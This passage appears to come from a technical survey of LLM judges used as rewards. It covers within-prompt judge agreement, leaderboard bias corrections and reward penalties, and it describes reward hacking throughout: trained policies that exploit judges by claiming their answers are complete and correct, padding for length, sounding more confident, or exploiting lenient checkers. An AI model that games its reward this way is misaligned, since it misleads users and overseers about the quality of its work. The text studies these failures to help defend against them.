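A policy can be too weak to learn from any judge, so it helps to compare training on a judge's rewards with training on correct labels. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points in 150 steps when the reward came from the answer key but stayed flat when it came from a judge, so the judge caused the failure. For example, the judge accepted an answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. A policy a third of that size showed no clear improvement with either reward.

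### Agreement within a prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores over a large set of answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that much of this correlation can be unrelated to the judge's ability to choose between answers to the same prompt.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from similar Llama systems. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores to reference scores released with the data. The correlation over all answers was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered it to 0.27.

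The difference arises because some prompts get better answers overall than others. The judge and the reference scores largely agree about which prompts these are, but this agreement doesn't help to choose among the four answers to a prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

Landesberg then had the judge choose the best of the four answers. Recovery is the judge's gain over a random choice, divided by the gain from always choosing the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was only 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. It used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of all pairs, so it often had to choose at random.

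The same pattern appeared with five judges on a smaller set of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The shared part in this study varies between prompts, not between systems, so it isn't the common-mode bias of a leaderboard. Like an offset, it affects neither a ranking of systems that answer the same prompts nor the choice among four answers to one prompt. But a leaderboard averages over thousands of prompts, so a judge that is only slightly better than chance on each prompt can still rank systems correctly if its errors are random. Picking one answer to one prompt involves no such averaging.

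Training also averages over many prompts, and random errors mostly slow it down. Landesberg did not train any policy and offers the link to training only as an analogy, so the study does not show what training on these judges would do. It does show that an overall correlation reveals little about the comparisons that training uses.

Most of the answers also came from different systems. In a small pilot with 24 prompts, all four answers came from one model, as they would in training. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the correlation within prompts was 0.29 and recovery was only 2%. With so few prompts, these figures are rough.

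Including a bad system makes a judge look much better. When Landesberg added answers from a deliberately unhelpful model, GPT-5's overall correlation as a judge rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, but it was no better at distinguishing the similar answers.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised recovery on 7,000 pairs from 21% to 61%, so part of the weakness came from its coarse scoring. But in smaller tests, having the judge compare all pairs among four answers, instead of scoring each answer separately, lowered recovery from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5.

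### When good ranking and good training go together

Some judges work well for both ranking and training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 versions of a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. More accurate versions ranked the agents better, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers also trained one agent with GRPO on four sources of reward and tested the results with a reliable checker.

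| Source of reward | Accuracy of its verdicts | Best success rate on the training tasks | Success rate on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate verdicts led to better agents. The comparison covers only four sources of reward, and the difference between GPT-5.2 and Qwen disappears on the full set of tasks if one compares final checkpoints instead of the best ones. Whether an agent has completed a phone task is also mostly a matter of fact, which leaves less room for a bias towards style.

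A judge that ranks systems correctly because its individual verdicts are right is a reasonable choice for training. But a judge can also rank systems correctly because its biases happen to cancel out, and the ranking looks the same in both cases. Telling the two apart requires checking the judge's verdicts on individual answers, preferably several answers from the policy about to be trained.

Even that check covers only the policy as it is before training. Liu and colleagues found that judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters worked better if they reasoned before scoring. With 1.7-billion-parameter judges, the training judge's scores for the policy rose to very high levels while the gold judge's scores eventually fell, even when the training judge reasoned first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) therefore rates policies at intervals during training with both the training judge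 and a stronger one. It keeps the two sets of Elo ratings separate, because two judges can give equal ratings and still disagree about individual answers.

Preferably, the judge that grades the trained policies should be unrelated to the one that trained them. Another *Judging the Judges*, an October 2026 paper about training on rubrics, used different judges to train policies on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the policies' answers on HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, then regraded the same answers.

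| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | −1.2 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the first three policies practically equal. GLM-5.3-Flash rated the one trained with DeepSeek clearly the best, and the one trained with GPT-4o no better than the one trained with Gemini. GLM-5.3-Flash may have its own biases, but the scores of the two policies trained with GPT judges fell the most when a judge from outside that family graded them. A developer who relied on GPT-4o-mini's scores could have chosen GPT-4o as a training judge and seen nothing wrong.

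## Correcting a leaderboard and correcting a reward

An evaluator who knows a judge is biased can try to subtract the bias from its scores. Subtracting the right amount from each system's average can fully correct a leaderboard, but the judge remains just as bad for training.

### Three ways to subtract a bias

After system A has trained on the judge, 98% of its answers include the claim that they are complete and correct. The judge's 1-point bonus for this claim puts A above B, the better system, on the leaderboard. The evaluator could subtract the same constant from every score, such as 0.53, the mean bias of the three systems. The evaluator could instead subtract each system's own average bias, which is 0.98 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.28 for C, or take 1 point off each answer that contains the claim.

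| Correction | A (quality 6.0) | B (quality 6.5) | C (quality 7.0) | Extra reward for an answer with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.98 | 6.82 | 7.28 | 1 |
| Same constant for every system | 6.45 | 6.29 | 6.75 | 1 |
| Each system's average bias | 6.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 1 |
| The bonus, answer by answer | 6.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant changes neither the order of the systems nor the training.

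Subtracting each system's average bias from its score restores the right order but doesn't fix training. The correction takes 0.98 off every one of A's answers, so the answers with the claim still score a point higher than those without it. Updating the correction as A changes doesn't help, because at any one step it is still the same number for every answer. The corrected average is useful for monitoring, though. A's developer could have seen it stay at 6.0 while the judge's average climbed to 6.98.

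Only the answer-by-answer correction repairs both the ranking and the reward, and it requires knowing the size of the bonus and which answers contain the claim.

Compressing the scores, as Feuer and colleagues do for evaluation, doesn't repair a reward either. Halving every score's distance from the centre halves the bonus, but also the score differences that reflect quality. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the compression.

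### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known leaderboard correction adjusts for length. In AlpacaEval, each system answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo. A system's score is its average probability of winning. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a system could gain many points just by being told to give as much detail as possible.

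The correction uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's verdict from which system wrote the answer, how the answer's length compares with the reference answer's, and how difficult the instruction is for the reference model. It then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the win rate from the other two terms. The table shows win rates for five systems, each told to be either concise or detailed.

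| System | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 it narrowed the gap by only two or three points, and for GPT-3.5 the gap grew slightly, although it shrank relative to the win rates. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since a request for detail can also produce better answers.

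On 38 systems, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, gained 20 places. The biggest losses were among open-source models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues note that this would make sense if those models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

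Developers could also try to exploit the correction. If a system truncated its answers to the questions it handled worst, the regression might attribute its losses to length and compensate for them. Dubois and colleagues therefore limit how much the length term can explain.

Later leaderboards adjust for more than length. In April 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced Arena-Hard-Auto and reported that it separated systems better and agreed more closely with Arena than length-controlled AlpacaEval did. That August, LMSYS (2024) added "style control" to Arena's own Bradley–Terry ranking, with terms for length, headings, bold type and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. *AdapAlpaca*, the method in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025), instead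 compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

These methods improve the scores of systems but not the rewards for individual answers. A developer could subtract the length term from each answer's reward, but would then need to know that the term measures bias rather than quality.

### Why comparisons don't reveal the bonus

As noted earlier, a judge's verdicts alone can't show how much of its preference for a feature is bias. The reason lies in the formula that Xu and colleagues use for the log-odds that the judge picks answer *i*, shown first, over answer *j*:

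log-odds = (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) + *c* · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) + *κ*

Here *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, *c* is the strength of the bias, and *κ* is the advantage of being shown first.

If the judge picks an answer with the claim over one without it 73% of the time, after adjusting for position, the log-odds are about 1. The answers could be equally good and the judge's bias, *c*, could be 1. The answer with the claim could also be better by 1 with *c* at 0, or worse by 1 with *c* at 2. More comparisons would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

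The same holds for any number of answers. Adding an amount *δ* to the quality of every answer with the feature and subtracting *δ* from *c* leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

(*θ*ᵢ + *δxᵢ*) − (*θ*ⱼ + *δxⱼ*) + (*c* − *δ*) · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + *c* · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

To check this on their 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues fixed *c* at various values and found the best-fitting qualities for each. Every value of *c* fitted equally well, to four decimal places. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear both first and second.

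If all the answers have the feature, *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ is always zero and *c* disappears from the formula, so the comparisons contain no information about the bias. The judge could rank these answers perfectly and still give higher scores to answers that make the claim when scoring a policy that makes it only some of the time.

AlpacaEval's regression avoids the exact form of this problem because it gives each system a single strength for all 805 answers, which vary in length. The verdicts therefore determine a length coefficient. But the coefficient only measures how length correlates with winning. If a system's answers tend to be longer when they contain more useful information, the coefficient partly measures quality.

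### Correction by assumption

Without more information, a statistician can separate bias from quality only by making an assumption. The method that Xu and colleagues study assumes that quality and the feature are unrelated. For an on/off feature, it then treats roughly the whole difference in average apparent quality between answers with and without the feature as bias.

On the scale of the running example, this difference is *b* + *d*, where *d* is the real difference in quality. If answers with the claim are 0.4 points better, the method estimates the 1-point bonus at 1.4, and the correction also removes the 0.4 points they earned for quality. If they are 0.4 points worse, the method estimates the bonus at 0.6, and the correction leaves 0.4 points of bias in place.

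In the small-step formula, *b* + *d* also determines whether the feature spreads in training. So a judge's scores for a policy's answers can show that training will make the claim more common, but not whether that would be bad.

The assumption was true by design for the answers about the Moon, because Xu and colleagues had assigned padding independently of quality. On those answers, the correction raised the share of the best answers found from 50% to 82% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and from 56% to 76% with GPT-4o-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred plain answers, the share fell from 93% to 87%. With a simulated unbiased judge, it also fell, from 86% to 79%.

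In Nectar, a collection in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, longer answers tended to rank higher. After correcting for length, 52% of the top two answers were found, down from 58%, a loss similar to the one on SummEval described earlier.

In simulations, the correction helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and the feature rose, until it did more harm than good. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 for a weak bias to 0.60 for a strong one, because removing a strong bias is worth losing more real quality. It also depended on the number of answers in the set. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these values as a threshold for a new task, and the correlation is unknown without trusted labels.

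Their safeguard is to collect some trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original does. With ten or more such comparisons, this rule never allowed a correction on sets where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But even with 40, it allowed the correction only 59% of the time on sets where the feature was irrelevant to quality.

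### The same content with and without the feature

A better way to measure the bonus is to show the judge two versions of the same content, one with the feature and one without. The two versions have the same quality, so *θ* cancels out and only *c* and the position effect remain. Showing the pair in both orders separates *c* from the position effect.

Xu and colleagues did this with factual statements, written either plainly or with authoritative-sounding padding. With only eight pieces of content, the verdicts were about 49,000 times as probable under the best estimate of *c* as under the worst value within 1 of it. With 40 pieces, the evidence was far stronger. When the researchers analysed the same verdicts without specifying which answers shared content, the fit was again exactly the same for every *c*.

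This design assumes that adding the feature leaves quality unchanged, and whether that holds depends on the target. If readers find headings helpful, the difference between the two versions includes a real gain. People can judge the same pairs to measure that gain, as they did for some of the Markdown pairs in *Judging the Judges*. Subtracting their preference from the judge's then gives an estimate of the bias.

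### Small errors in a correction

A rough estimate of the bonus can be enough to correct a leaderboard. If the evaluator subtracts only 0.6 points per claim instead of 1, the averages become 6.39 for A, 6.63 for B and 7.11 for C, which is the right order.

A partial correction helps less in training than on a leaderboard. In the earlier group of eight equally good answers, the remaining 0.4-point bonus produces the same advantages as the full bonus. With a KL penalty of *β* = 0.2, training would raise the share of the original A's answers that make the claim from 30% to 76%, compared with 98% under the full bonus.

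*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about answers that a weak checker passes and a stronger one catches. If a caught answer loses only part of its undeserved reward, its advantage stays positive. The paper proposes putting caught answers as far below the others as they had been above. With six failed answers at 0 and two undeserved passes at 1, the caught answers would get −1, so training would discourage them instead of reinforcing them. In one run on programming problems, a penalty of −0.25 stopped the exploitation, as the standard −2.5 had. Reversing the reward makes sense for answers that really failed, but it would be too harsh on good answers that contain some self-praise.

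Errors in detecting the feature can matter even more. Suppose a program subtracts the full point whenever it finds the claim, but always misses one wording, which the original A uses in 6% of its answers. A's average on the leaderboard would be just 0.06 points too high. But with *β* = 0.2, training would multiply the odds of that wording by 148, and A would end up using it in about 90% of its answers. If the program instead missed a fifth of all claims at random, the average remaining bonus would be 0.2 points, and the share of answers with the claim would rise only to 54%.

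Subtracting too much from the reward also does harm. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trains a model to answer from source passages without simply copying them. It uses the smallest penalty at which a copied sentence gets no more reward than one the model writes itself, because a larger penalty would push the model further from its sources. The paper reports that this effect already appears in the model's refusals to answer.

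When a program can check correctness, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a simpler solution, which is to multiply the format reward by the correctness reward instead of adding them. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong but two are neatly formatted, adding the rewards makes training promote only those two. Multiplying them gives all eight answers zero, so the rewards don't push the model in any direction. However, most tasks that need a language-model judge have no such check.

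### A penalty that causes another problem

A penalty that works as intended on one feature can still change another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a public reward model's scores, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, with four runs per setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires it to produce the answer itself. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy changed during training, so training alone doesn't explain the shift.

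The small-step formula suggests how this can happen. Subtracting *λ* points per unit of length changes the average of any other feature *g* by

−*η* · *λ* · Cov(*g*, length)

If a policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, perhaps because caveats take up words, the covariance between length and confident tone is negative, so a length penalty makes the policy sound more confident.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or removes real quality. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the difference appears only in what a policy writes after training on the corrected judge. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had the evidence needed to rule out such side effects. They recommend testing a correction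 on at least two starting policies, either by training them or by having the judge select the best of several answers from each, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

Even a list like that can be incomplete. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to name the features behind a decision, and the true score could be calculated exactly. Training on one flawed checker led the model to name eight features when only three mattered, but its explanations stayed a normal length.

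*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) therefore adds penalties as new exploits appear. A language model removes overlapping penalties, which would punish the same habit twice. If the claim carried a 1-point bonus and two 1-point penalties, an answer would lose a net point for containing it.

### Three quantities to measure

Before trusting a ranking, an evaluator should measure the prevalence gaps between systems. If the gaps are not close to zero, the evaluator should multiply each one by the estimated bonus and compare the result with the difference between the two systems' scores.

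For training, the developer needs to measure the judge's bonus, preferably by comparing its scores for paired versions of the policy's own answers. A bonus measured on other models' answers may not apply, particularly if the judge's scores are close to the top of the scale.

The developer also needs to know how much the feature varies within the policy, meaning among its answers to the same prompt, and measuring this takes several answers per prompt. If two out of eight answers contain the claim, 12 of the 28 possible pairs differ, and half of that fraction, about 0.21, estimates *p*(1 − *p*) for the prompt. The developer then averages these estimates over prompts.

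Neither the bonus nor the variation is enough alone. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* concludes that policies exploit a checker's excessive leniency towards a behaviour only if they can reach that behaviour. The small policies in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, for instance, did not naturally give worthless answers often enough for exploitation to begin.

The variation also has to be measured again during training. In system A, it was 0.21 when 30% of the answers made the claim, but only 0.02 when 98% did. The later figure was low because nearly every answer already made the claim.
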